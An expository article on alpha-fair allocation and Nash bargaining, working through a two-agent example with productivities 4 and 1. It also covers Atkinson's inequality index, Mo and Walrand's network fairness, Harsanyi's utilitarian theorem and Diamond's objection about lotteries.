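# Dividing a shared resource by alpha-fairness and Nash bargaining

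## Utilities, the Pareto frontier and the point of disagreement

Alpha-fairness and Nash bargaining are two rules for dividing a shared resource, such as money, hospital beds or network capacity, among agents, which may be people, firms or network connections. Usually many divisions are efficient, meaning that no agent can do better without another doing worse, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which to choose. Alpha-fairness chooses among them using a single number, alpha, which sets how strongly the rule favours agents who are doing badly. Nash bargaining chooses the division that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what each would have without an agreement.

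The rules come from different fields. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what an opportunity to cooperate should be worth to each of two rational people, and derived an answer from a few axioms, or conditions on a reasonable settlement. Theorists still work in this style: Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, surveys about ten years of results in some fifty pages. Alpha comes from welfare economics, which ranks whole distributions of well-being. Anthony Atkinson used it in a 1970 paper to express aversion to inequality. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit that paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, but add that Atkinson would have pointed to similar independent work by Kolm.

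Network engineers came to the same formulas while deciding how fast each connection may send data over shared links. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analysed proportional fairness, which is the case alpha = 1. *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000) extended it to a family of criteria indexed by alpha. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks* (Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg, 2000) showed that the alpha = 1 case is a Nash bargaining solution.

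### Resource and utility

An agent's utility is a number for how well the agent does under a division, as distinct from how much the agent receives. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) have Jones and Smith share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for a certain vitamin. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's extracts 50 from either. If each receives six of both fruits, each ends up with 600 milligrams. But Jones gets no vitamin from the six avocados, and giving them to Smith would raise Smith to 900 milligrams without reducing Jones's total. If Smith instead extracts only 20 milligrams per fruit, the same equal split of fruit yields 600 milligrams for Jones and 240 for Smith. *Freer than others*, a London Review of Books review of the economist Amartya Sen's work, makes the general point that equal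 rations of food mean unequal nutrition because bodies differ.

Vitamins are measured in milligrams, but most utilities have no natural unit. Nash used the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives an agent's utilities from its choices among gambles. In Nash's example, an even chance of a Buick or a Cadillac has a utility exactly halfway between the utilities of the two cars. If u describes an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. This raises a serious question about whether one agent's units can be compared with another's. Yaïche and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using the measurable transmission rate of each connection instead, arguing that engineers know users' utilities only qualitatively.

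### The feasible set and its frontier

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that some division of the resource can produce. With two agents, it is a region on a graph with one agent's utility on each axis. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace the idea to Paul Samuelson's work of 1947. They value it because it combines the amount of resource, the physical constraints and the agents' preferences in one description, so the decision-maker only has to choose a point from the set.

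Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same consequences of failure count as one problem, however different they are otherwise, and critics have objected to this, as Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's evidence supports the critics. With the original figures, 100 and 50 milligrams, 82% of their respondents thought it most just to give Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, which leaves both with 800 milligrams. Other respondents saw the same figures presented as the prices, in cents per pound, that Jones and Smith would pay for fruit they enjoy, and only 28% of them chose that division. Alpha-fairness and Nash bargaining use only the utilities, so they must treat the two cases alike.

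The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where no agent can gain unless another loses. Any point off the frontier wastes something, as the equal split of fruit did. The frontier normally contains infinitely many points, and Yaïche and colleagues describe the engineer's problem as choosing which one to run the network at.

It also matters for the mathematics whether the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies wholly inside it. Lotteries can make a set convex. Kıbrıs describes a couple who cannot agree between the park and the movies on Sunday. If they toss a coin, each one's expected utility is the average of their utilities from the two outings, and a biased coin can reach any other point on the line between the two outcomes. In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter nine indivisible objects. The 512 ways to distribute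 the objects appear as separate points on the graph, and lotteries over them fill in a solid polygon. Taking turns has the same effect when agents use a resource repeatedly, since averaging utilities over many days is like averaging them over the two sides of a coin.

A lottery leaves somebody disappointed after the draw. Nash accepted this and allowed that a fair bargain might mean letting chance decide who gains.

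If the set of feasible utilities is not convex, a rule may fail to select a single division. Suppose that only the utility pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) are available, and that both agents get nothing if they fail to agree. The product of the gains is 3 for both pairs, so Nash's rule does not choose between them. Allowing the agents to toss a fair coin adds the expected utilities (2, 2), whose product of 4 breaks the tie. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and contains its boundary, which ensures that a best point exists. Similar assumptions remain common. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, a 2026 paper on problems with several parties, describes the feasible set as typically closed and convex.

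### Two agents and one unit of resource

Let agents A and B share one unit of a resource. A makes 4 units of utility from each unit of resource and B makes 1. If A receives the amount x and B the rest, then u_A = 4x and u_B = 1 − x, and eliminating x gives the frontier:

u_A/4 + u_B = 1

With A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the Pareto frontier is a straight line from (0, 1), where B has everything, to (4, 0), where A does. The agents could also leave some of the resource unused, so the feasible set is the whole triangle between this line and the axes.

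| Resource to A | Resource to B | u_A | u_B | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

An equal split of the resource gives A four times B's utility. For their utilities to be equal, B must hold four-fifths of the resource. Anywhere on the line, raising B's utility by one unit lowers A's by four. If the resource were indivisible, allocating it by a fair coin toss would give A and B expected utilities of 2 and 0.5 respectively, the same as the equal split.

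The difference in productivity tilts the frontier. If both agents made 1 unit of utility per unit of resource, the line would run from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and every division would have the same total utility. Mo and Walrand show that, for identical connections on a single link, maximising the sum of any increasing, strictly concave function of the rates (one with diminishing returns) produces equal shares. Every alpha above zero therefore gives the same division, and the choice of alpha matters only when the agents differ. In networks the difference often comes from distance, since a connection that crosses five links uses capacity on all five to deliver what a short connection delivers with one.

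A limit on an agent's use of the resource can shorten the frontier. Suppose that B can use at most 0.6 of the resource, just as a connection may have a peak rate above which extra capacity is useless. B's utility then stops rising at 0.6, so the frontier runs from (4, 0) only as far as (1.6, 0.6), where B has all it can use and A has the remaining 0.4. The first two divisions in the table are still possible, but (0.8, 0.8) is not.

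Above the cut, the feasible set has a flat top, made up of the points where B has 0.6 and A has anything from 0 to 1.6. Kıbrıs's distinction between the Pareto set and the weak Pareto set applies here. The point (0.8, 0.6), for instance, is weakly Pareto optimal because no alternative makes both agents better off. But A could still gain without making B worse off, so the point is not on the frontier as defined above.

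Rescaling utilities can remove the tilt but not the cut. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, a 2026 paper on two-person bargaining, follows the common practice of scaling utilities so that each player's maximum is 1. Here that means dividing A's utility by 4, which makes the original triangle symmetrical. No such rescaling makes the capped set symmetrical. With both maxima set to 1, its corner is at (0.4, 1), so B can reach its maximum while A keeps 40% of its own, but A can reach its maximum only if B gets nothing.

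### The disagreement point

The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the agents receive if they reach no agreement. For Bill and Jack in Nash's example, it is the value of what they already own, 12 for Bill and 6 for Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which raises their utilities to 24 and 11. Their gains over the disagreement point are 12 and 5. In the networks of Yaïche and colleagues, the disagreement point is the minimum guaranteed rate that each connection requires to take part.

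Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs every agent's consent, whereas any one agent can bring about disagreement alone. No agent will therefore accept less than its disagreement utility, and this rules out parts of the frontier. Suppose that if the talks failed, A could get 1 unit of utility elsewhere and B could get nothing. A would refuse every division that gives it less than 1, which rules out the part of the line from (1, 0.75) up to (0, 1), including the equal-utility point (0.8, 0.8). If B also had a fallback, worth 0.25, B would refuse everything beyond (3, 0.25) at the other end. If the fallbacks were instead worth 3 to A and 0.5 to B, no division could satisfy both, since 3/4 + 0.5 is more than 1. Deciding what the agents' fallbacks are, or ought to be, is a separate and harder problem. In the running example, both are zero unless the text gives other figures.

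### What moves the frontier

Neither a higher alpha nor a better fallback for one agent shifts the frontier. In Mo and Walrand's model, the capacities of the links and the routes of the connections determine which rates are feasible, and alpha affects only the choice among them. Likewise, for A and B, as alpha rises from 0 through 1 and then without limit, the chosen point moves along a fixed line from (4, 0) through (2, 0.5) towards (0.8, 0.8).

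The disagreement point similarly affects which point on the frontier is chosen. With both fallbacks at zero, the Nash bargaining solution is (2, 0.5). If A's fallback is 1 instead, the quantity to maximise becomes (u_A − 1) × u_B. On the frontier u_A equals 4 − 4u_B, so this is (3 − 4u_B) × u_B, which peaks at u_B = 0.375. The solution moves along the same frontier to (2.5, 0.375), in A's favour. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* relies on this separation, with axioms that mainly concern changes in the disagreement point while the feasible set stays fixed. Some models, including Kıbrıs's, count lotteries between agreement and disagreement as feasible, so the disagreement point helps shape the region below the frontier. It doesn't affect the frontier itself, because agents who can all gain from an agreement do better to settle than to risk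 a breakdown.

The frontier moves only if the resource changes or what the agents can do with it changes. With two units instead of one, it would run from (0, 2) to (8, 0). With one unit, halving A's productivity would move its lower end from (4, 0) to (2, 0), and the cap on B cuts off its top. Diminishing returns or risk aversion make the frontier curve. Kıbrıs shows this with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff t that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. When the payoffs are 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate, the frontier is straight and the Nash bargaining solution sets the tariff at one half. When the candidate is more averse to risk, with a payoff equal to the square root of t, the frontier curves outward and the tariff falls to one third.

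## How the alpha-fair rule works

To pick a point on the frontier, the alpha-fair rule gives each feasible division a score and chooses the division with the highest. If α stands for alpha and the agents have utilities u_1, u_2 and so on, the score is

W = Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1−α), when α is not 1

W = Σ log u_i, when α is 1

where Σ means adding up over all the agents and log is the natural logarithm. At α = 0 the score is total utility, and at α = 2 it is minus the sum of 1/u_i. Dividing by 1 − α matters only for its sign. Above 1 the exponent is negative, so u^(1−α) falls as utility rises, and dividing by a negative number turns this into an increase. At α = 1 the power formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm fills the gap. Subtracting 1/(1−α) from every term doesn't change how the divisions rank, and (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α) tends to log u as α approaches 1.

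*Fair Prophets* (2026), which studies a planner allocating scarce resources one decision at a time, treats these functions as the standard one-parameter family. The notation varies between papers. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), alpha is the exponent itself, so alpha = 1 gives total utility, and the worst-off agent takes priority as alpha goes to minus infinity.

### What one more unit of utility counts for

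The derivative of the score with respect to agent i's utility is u_i^(−α), so a small gain adds more to the score when it goes to an agent with less utility. If one agent has half the utility of another, a small gain to the poorer agent counts 2^α times as much as the same gain to the richer one. That is about 1.4 times as much at α = 0.5, twice at α = 1, four times at α = 2 and 1,024 times at α = 10. At α = 2, a small transfer from the richer agent to the poorer one therefore raises the score even if almost three-quarters of the transferred utility is lost.

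Bertsimas and colleagues explain that alpha is called "inequality aversion" because it controls how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as an agent becomes better off. For a given alpha, one agent's priority over another depends only on the ratio of their utilities, so an agent with 1 unit has the same priority over an agent with 2 as an agent with 100 has over an agent with 200.

For any positive alpha, the marginal value of an agent's utility grows without limit as that utility approaches zero. So if the feasible set is convex and contains a division that gives everyone positive utility, the rule will choose one that does. Maximizing total utility can leave some agents with none.

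### The division between A and B

Suppose that agent i makes r_i units of utility from each unit of resource and receives the amount x_i, so that u_i = r_i x_i. A little more resource for agent i raises the score at the rate

r_i × (r_i x_i)^(−α) = r_i^(1−α) × x_i^(−α)

At the best division this rate must be the same for every agent. Otherwise, moving some resource from an agent with a lower rate to an agent with a higher one would raise the score. Setting every rate equal to a common number and solving for x_i shows that

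x_i is proportional to r_i^((1−α)/α)

Multiplying by r_i once more gives utilities proportional to r_i^(1/α). A makes 4 units and B makes 1, so A's utility is 4^(1/α) times B's. At α = 0.5 the ratio is 16. Putting u_A = 16u_B into the frontier equation, u_A/4 + u_B = 1, gives 5u_B = 1, so B has 0.2 and A has 3.2. The other rows follow in the same way, except for α = 0, where the formula would divide by zero. In that case A gets everything, because each unit of resource adds 4 to total utility if it goes to A and 1 if it goes to B.

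| Alpha | Resource to A | Resource to B | u_A | u_B | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Infinity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A gets more utility from each unit of the resource, which is a reason to give A more of it. But A also has more utility already, so each further unit of utility for A counts for less. When α is below 1, the first effect is larger and the more productive agent gets more of the resource. When α is above 1, the second is larger and the less productive agent gets more. When α is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the agents get equal amounts of the resource, however different their productivities are.

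Even at α = 2, where A holds only a third of the resource, A has twice B's utility. Total utility falls with each row down the table, and Bertsimas and colleagues have worked out limits on how far it can fall.

### Utilities or amounts of resource

The table applies the formula to utilities. If a planner applies it to amounts of the resource instead, the score is Σ x_i^(1−α)/(1−α), which does not depend on the agents' productivity. Every positive alpha then splits the resource in half, as it does for identical connections on a single link, and produces the utilities (2, 0.5). At α = 0, every division that uses the whole resource gets the same score. With α = 2, B therefore gets half of the resource if the planner scores amounts and two-thirds if the planner scores utilities.

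Network engineers usually use transmission rates as the utilities, and alpha still makes a difference because a network is more than one pool. *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) gives the example of four links in a row, all of equal capacity. One long connection crosses all four, and each link also carries one short connection. Proportional fairness gives the long connection a fifth of each link, while max-min gives it half. At α = 2 it would get a third. Each unit of rate given to the long connection takes one unit from each of the four short ones, so a short connection's rate is 4^(1/α) times the long one's. The ratio between A and B is the same because they also trade utility at four to one.

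### Mo and Walrand's definition

Mo and Walrand wanted to know whether the computers at the two ends of each connection could reach a fair set of rates without any help from the routers in between. They also needed a meaning for "fair". Max-min gives absolute priority to fairness between users, and they looked for a compromise between that and making good use of the links. Mo and Walrand's definition compares the chosen division with every alternative. Write u for the chosen rates or utilities, v for any other feasible ones, and p_i for a positive weight on agent i. The choice u is fair if, for every v,

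Σ p_i × (v_i − u_i) / u_i^α ≤ 0

With equal weights and α = 1, each term is a proportional change, so the condition defines proportional fairness. A higher α divides each change by a higher power of what the agent has, so changes for agents who have little matter more.

The equal split (2, 0.5) fails this test at α = 2. In a move to (0.8, 0.8), A loses 1.2 units, which count as 1.2/4 = 0.3. B gains 0.3 units, which count as 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, so the sum is +0.9. From (1.33, 0.67), a move to any other point on the frontier gives a sum of zero, and a move below the frontier gives a negative sum.

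Mo and Walrand prove that a division passes the test exactly when it maximises the weighted score, Σ p_i u_i^(1−α)/(1−α). The sum in the test is the slope of that score toward v. Because the score curves downward in every direction, a division has the highest feasible score if the score doesn't slope up in any feasible direction from it.

The weights let a planner favour some agents for reasons other than low utility. Cousins (2021) suggests in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that they could represent the sizes of groups, so that splitting a group into parts with equal utility changes nothing. In the linear example, each agent's share of the resource becomes proportional to p_i^(1/α) × r_i^((1−α)/α). If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, then at α = 1 A gets three-quarters of the resource and the utilities are (3, 0.25). At α = 2 they are about (1.86,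 0.54). As alpha grows, p_i^(1/α) tends to 1, and the utilities approach (0.8, 0.8) whatever the weights. A planner who wants weighted max-min therefore has to include the weights in its definition.

Mo and Walrand found a simple way to implement the rule for α = 1. Each connection estimates how many of its packets are waiting in queues and adjusts how much it sends until that number equals its weight. It needs no information about other connections. In a simulation of five connections with equal weights but different delays, the fastest got about 1.3 times the throughput of the slowest. With TCP Reno, an existing congestion control method, the ratio was about 3.1. In another run, weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 : 9 produced throughputs of roughly 1 : 2.7 : 4.4 : 6.3 : 8.

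When α is above 1, the target number of waiting packets has to grow as a connection slows down. Mo and Walrand proved that a modified version of this method settles at stable rates under certain conditions, but they considered it more interesting in theory than in practice because the queues would vary too much. The formula is also used outside networks. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, uses it as the common objective for several AI agents that learn together.

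### Why a very high alpha gives max-min

A division is max-min fair if no agent can gain without a loss to another agent whose utility is no higher. The utilities need not be equal. If B can use only 0.6 of the resource, the max-min utilities are (1.6, 0.6), because lowering A's utility to 0.6 would not help B. The alpha-fair rule gives this division at every alpha above about 1.41. Without the cap on B, the max-min utilities are equal, and no finite alpha reaches them exactly. At α = 10 the utilities are (0.89, 0.78), and A's comes within 1% of B's only when alpha reaches about 140.

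Mo and Walrand prove by contradiction that the alpha-fair allocation always tends to max-min as alpha grows, and they credit the proof to Le Boudec. Suppose the chosen rates approached a division that was not max-min fair. Then some connection could gain a small amount while only better-off connections lost. At most one connection on each full link along the route would have to lose, so the number of losers has a fixed limit, M. Each unit gained counts for at least a^(−α), where a is slightly above the gainer's rate, and each unit lost counts for at most b^(−α), where b is slightly below the losers' rates. The amounts can be small enough that a is less than b.

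The transfer therefore raises the score if (b/a)^α is greater than M. Since b/a is above 1, this holds once alpha is high enough. If a is 0.8, b is 0.9 and there are a hundred losers, the threshold is about 39. But the alpha-fair rates already have the highest possible score, so this is a contradiction. The possible rates form a closed and bounded set with only one max-min fair point, so the alpha-fair rates must converge to that point as alpha grows.

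Le Boudec's own version of the proof requires the value of an extra unit at any higher level to become negligible compared with its value at a lower level. Allocations under other families of functions with this property also approach the max-min allocation.

### Atkinson's measure of inequality

Mo and Walrand do not cite Atkinson, who set out to measure income inequality in a 1970 paper. Like Hugh Dalton, who had worked on the problem in 1920, he thought that any such measure rests on a view about social welfare. He drew on the theory of choice under risk, as *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) describes. A cautious person would exchange a gamble for a guaranteed sum smaller than its average payoff. Atkinson's counterpart to that sum for a society is the equally distributed equivalent, which *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) defines as the income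 that, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution.

For n agents the equivalent is

e = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

or the geometric mean when α = 1. Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 − e/m, where m is the ordinary average. The equal split of the resource gives A and B utilities of 2 and 0.5, with an average of 1.25. At α = 1 the equivalent is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1, so the index is 0.2. In other words, a planner with α = 1 would give up as much as 20% of total utility to have the rest shared equally. The same pair of utilities gives very different results at other values of alpha:

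| Alpha | Equally distributed equivalent of (2, 0.5) | Atkinson's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Infinity | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The division with the highest equivalent always has the highest alpha-fair score too. At α = 2, (2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8) tie with an equivalent of 0.8, while the best division, (1.33, 0.67), reaches 0.89. Cousins prefers such averages to plain sums because an average has the same units as the quantities averaged, whereas the units of the sum change with alpha. At α = 2, the sum is in units of one over utility.

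Atkinson's index also fixed a defect in Dalton's. Dalton compared the average welfare that people get from their incomes with the welfare they would get if everyone had the average income. If welfare is the logarithm of income, incomes of 2 and 0.5 give an average welfare of zero, so Dalton's index is 1, its value for the worst possible inequality. Adding 1 to the welfare function changes no ranking, but it lowers Dalton's index to 0.18. Atkinson's index is 0.2 in both cases.

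Atkinson applied the formula directly to incomes, without estimating how much people benefit from them. Dividing a fixed sum of money this way would give an equal split at every positive alpha, as with the amounts of resource above. The curve in the formula expresses the planner's attitude to inequality. Bertsimas and colleagues warn against confusing this with people's own taste for money.

### Why powers and logarithms

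There are many other ways to favour the worse off, but two conditions are enough to rule out nearly all of them. One is that the score is a sum, with the same function f applied to each agent's utility. The other is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number, such as when changing from pounds to pence, never changes the ranking. Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, derives the result in a few lines. The priority of an agent at level x over an agent at level y is f′(x)/f′(y), the ratio of what an extra unit counts for each. If units do not matter, this ratio must stay the same when both levels are multiplied by any number t:

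f′(x)/f′(y) = f′(tx)/f′(ty)

Cross-multiplying, differentiating with respect to t and then setting t to 1 gives

x f″(x)/f′(x) = y f″(y)/f′(y)

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both equal a constant, which we call −α. Then f′(x) is proportional to x^(−α), and integrating gives the power formula, or the logarithm when α is 1. Fine notes that if the planner need not treat the agents alike, the only change is a weight in front of each term.

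The definition so far allows alpha to be negative. At α = −1, the score is half the sum of squares, which ranks (4, 0) above (2, 2). The Pigou–Dalton principle excludes this by requiring that a transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one never lowers the score, provided it doesn't reverse their positions. *From Fairness to Efficiency in Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026), which scores how fairly two traders split the gains from a deal, shows that the averages that satisfy the principle are exactly those with α ≥ 0. Total utility, the case α = 0, just meets this requirement, because transfers that keep the total the same don't change it. The paper also considers a stricter condition, that a deal in which one trader takes everything must score zero. Only an alpha of 1 or more meets it. At α = 0.5, for example, the division (4, 0) still has an equivalent of 1.

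Each of the two original conditions can be challenged. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) traces the result to axioms of Gérard Debreu and William Gorman. Their central idea is separability, which means that an agent whose utility is the same under two options should not affect the choice between them. Gini welfare is an alternative that breaks this rule. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) describes it as weighting agents by their rank. For example, the weights might be 9 for the lowest of three utilities, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the highest, with a choice between giving agents A and B utilities of (2, 0.5) or (1.2, 0.7). If a third agent, C, has 0, the first option wins by 3 to 2.6. If C has 10, the second wins by 18.7 to 18.5, although the choice makes no difference to C. Someone who thinks that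 an agent's position relative to others matters in its own right may welcome this, and Fine suggests that adding up separate welfares makes most sense for isolated individuals.

Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed an alternative score. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility leaves its ranking unchanged, but multiplying everyone's utility by the same number may change it. The score adds up terms of the form −e^(−κu), where κ has the same role as alpha. On the frontier between A and B, Kolm's score fixes the difference between their utilities at log 4 divided by κ, whereas alpha-fairness fixes their ratio. With κ = 1, the division is about (1.91, 0.52). If the planner measures utility in units a tenth as large and keeps κ at 1, the division becomes about (0.91, 0.77) in the original units.

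Alpha-fairness avoids this problem but depends on where the zero of each utility scale is set. At α = 1, adding 1 to both utilities before applying the formula moves the division from (2, 0.5) to (3.5, 0.125). Every rule with a positive alpha has this dependence to some degree. According to *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), ranking by total utility is the only separable rule that treats agents alike, respects unanimous preferences and the Pigou–Dalton principle, and never changes its ranking when a single agent's zero is shifted. For most values of alpha, changing the units of one agent alone can also change the ranking.

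Because the rule does not depend on units, it also gives inequality the same weight at every level of prosperity. A single fixed alpha therefore cannot represent the view that equality is most urgent when people lack basic necessities, or the view that it becomes more important once those needs are met. Fine describes the choice between these views as whether inequality is "an ethical necessity or a luxury".

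### Separating fairness from total utility

Atkinson's equivalent is the average utility multiplied by one minus the index. The average depends only on the total, and the other factor depends only on how the agents share it. At α = 2, the division (2, 0.5) scores 1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8, and (0.8, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The scores are equal because the first division's larger total exactly offsets its inequality.

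Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, arrived at a similar separation by starting with fairness alone. Their five axioms require a fairness measure to change continuously with the allocation and to stay the same when every share is multiplied by the same positive number. When all agents have equal shares, adding one more must make less and less difference as the group grows. The fairness of a whole population must be computable from the fairness between groups and within them. For two agents, an equal split must be at least as fair as giving everything to one. The measures that satisfy these axioms include entropy and Jain's index, which engineers commonly use to report how evenly a network's resources are shared. All of them are Schur-concave, which means that a transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one never makes the result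 less fair, provided the transfer is no larger than the gap between them.

If T is the total and s_i is agent i's share of it, the alpha-fair score for α other than 1 is

W = [Σ s_i^(1−α)] × T^(1−α) / (1−α)

The bracket is a power of one of these fairness measures, and the rest depends only on the total. Lan and colleagues show that alpha-fairness gives the bracket as much weight as possible without sometimes rewarding waste.

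Atkinson's two factors at α = 2 illustrate the effect. Suppose that A's utility could rise from 2 to 4 while B's stayed at 1. The average would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 and the fairness factor would fall from 0.89 to 0.64. Their product would rise from 1.33 to 1.6, so the planner would accept the change. If the planner squared the fairness factor to give it more weight, the score would instead fall from 1.19 to 1.02. The planner would then refuse A two extra units of utility, even though B would lose nothing.

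## The case for the largest total

At α = 0, a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it, so one division is better than another only if its total is larger. Utilitarians regard this as a form of equal treatment, since nobody's interests weigh more than anyone else's. Many planners already maximise totals. Bertsimas and colleagues give the examples of hospitals that maximise the number of patients treated and transplant services that maximise the expected years of healthy life from donated organs. Jeremy Bentham instructed his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument in Bentham for summing utilities rather than combining them in some other way.

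### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from choices between gambles. The first two premises are that each agent ranks gambles by expected utility and that the planner does too. The third links these rankings: if every agent finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if some agent also strictly prefers it, the planner does too. (The 1955 version only required the planner to be indifferent when all the agents were, which left open the possibility of negative weights.)

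Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a short proof that these premises lead to a weighted sum. It can be worked through with A and B. Let W be the planner's utility for each pair of the agents' utilities, with W(0, 0) = 0. Suppose that one coin toss leads to (2, 0.5) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, while another leads to (2, 0) on heads and (0, 0.5) on tails. In both tosses A has an even chance of 2 or nothing, and B has an even chance of 0.5 or nothing. Neither agent minds which toss takes place, so the planner must be indifferent as well. Averaging over heads and tails then gives

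W(2, 0.5) = W(2, 0) + W(0, 0.5)

Now keep B at zero. Since 2 is halfway between 0 and 4, A is indifferent between 2 for certain and an even chance of 4 or nothing. The planner must agree, so W(2, 0) is half of W(4, 0). Repeating the argument with other probabilities makes W(u_A, 0) proportional to u_A, and the same holds for B. The result is

W = a × u_A + b × u_B

where a and b are positive weights.

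A planner who applies a positive alpha to these utilities therefore has to give up one of the premises. Suppose the planner uses α = 0.5, scores each outcome and averages the scores. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 1) scores 3, while getting (1.9, 0.45) for certain scores about 4.1, so the planner rejects the toss. But both agents would prefer the toss, because it gives them expected utilities of 2 and 0.5. The planner could respect that preference by applying the formula to expected utilities instead, but would then no longer rank gambles by the average score of their outcomes.

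The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which determine who gets the resource when the frontier is straight. A gets all of it if b is less than 4a, and B gets all of it if b is more than 4a. Equal weights require a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If 1 unit represents the same level for both agents, (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be equally good, so a equals b. The principle applies only if the agents' levels can be compared.

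Another of Harsanyi's arguments leads to equal weights more directly. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he considers a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because it suits millionaires. This is a personal preference, but it would become a moral judgement if the millionaire chose as though he had the same chance of occupying any position in either society. Someone with an equal chance of being A or B has an expected utility of (u_A + u_B)/2, which is 2 at (4, 0), 1.25 at the equal split and 0.8 at (0.8, 0.8), so a rational chooser would pick (4, 0). In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi maintains that the plain average follows without additional ethical postulates. However, the chooser must still judge how being A with 4 units compares with being B with 1, so this argument also relies on comparisons between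 agents.

### Diamond's objection

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about the planner's ranking. Suppose one indivisible good is worth 1 to either of two people, and the planner is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under expected utility, tossing a coin for the good is then no better than giving it to the first person. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both a chance. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots.

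Harsanyi replied that by this reasoning the planner could never stop tossing coins, because once the first person had won, a second toss would again seem fairer than handing over the good. He also argued that birth and upbringing are already a lottery, and asked why an official lottery should be any fairer.

Epstein and Segal answer that the two people no longer have equal claims after the toss, because the loser has had a fair chance. They replace Harsanyi's sum with a quadratic function of expected utilities, such as the product of the two. Under the product, the toss scores 0.25 and an outright gift scores zero. In one of their examples, two people share an indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money. After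 the toss, a planner who reapplied the formula would give all the money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Epstein and Segal therefore revise the formula after the toss to account for the loser's earlier chance, so the original plan remains the best.

The revision stops the endless tossing, but it makes the right decision today depend on the chances people had in the past. This bears on Harsanyi's point about birth, because if nature has already held a fair lottery, another may add nothing. Epstein and Segal leave open how far back the planner should look. A utilitarian can respond more simply by treating the denial of a fair chance as a harm to the person who suffers it. The outright gift then has a lower total than the toss, and the planner can go on adding up utilities.

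### Paying the other agent

Another argument for the largest total relies on payments between A and B, and needs no gambles or comparisons of well-being. If A and B turn the resource into money, value money linearly, and can pay each other, then A can take the whole resource, make 4, and pay B to stand aside.

| Arrangement | A ends with | B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha = 1, no payment | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
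| A takes everything, pays nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A takes everything, pays 1.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4 |
| A takes everything, pays 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Any payment between 0.5 and 2 leaves both agents better off than an equal split of the resource. A payment of 1.25 shares the improvement equally, so each agent gains 0.75. Both agents also do better with this payment than under the division that puts the worst-off agent first, which gives each of them 0.8.

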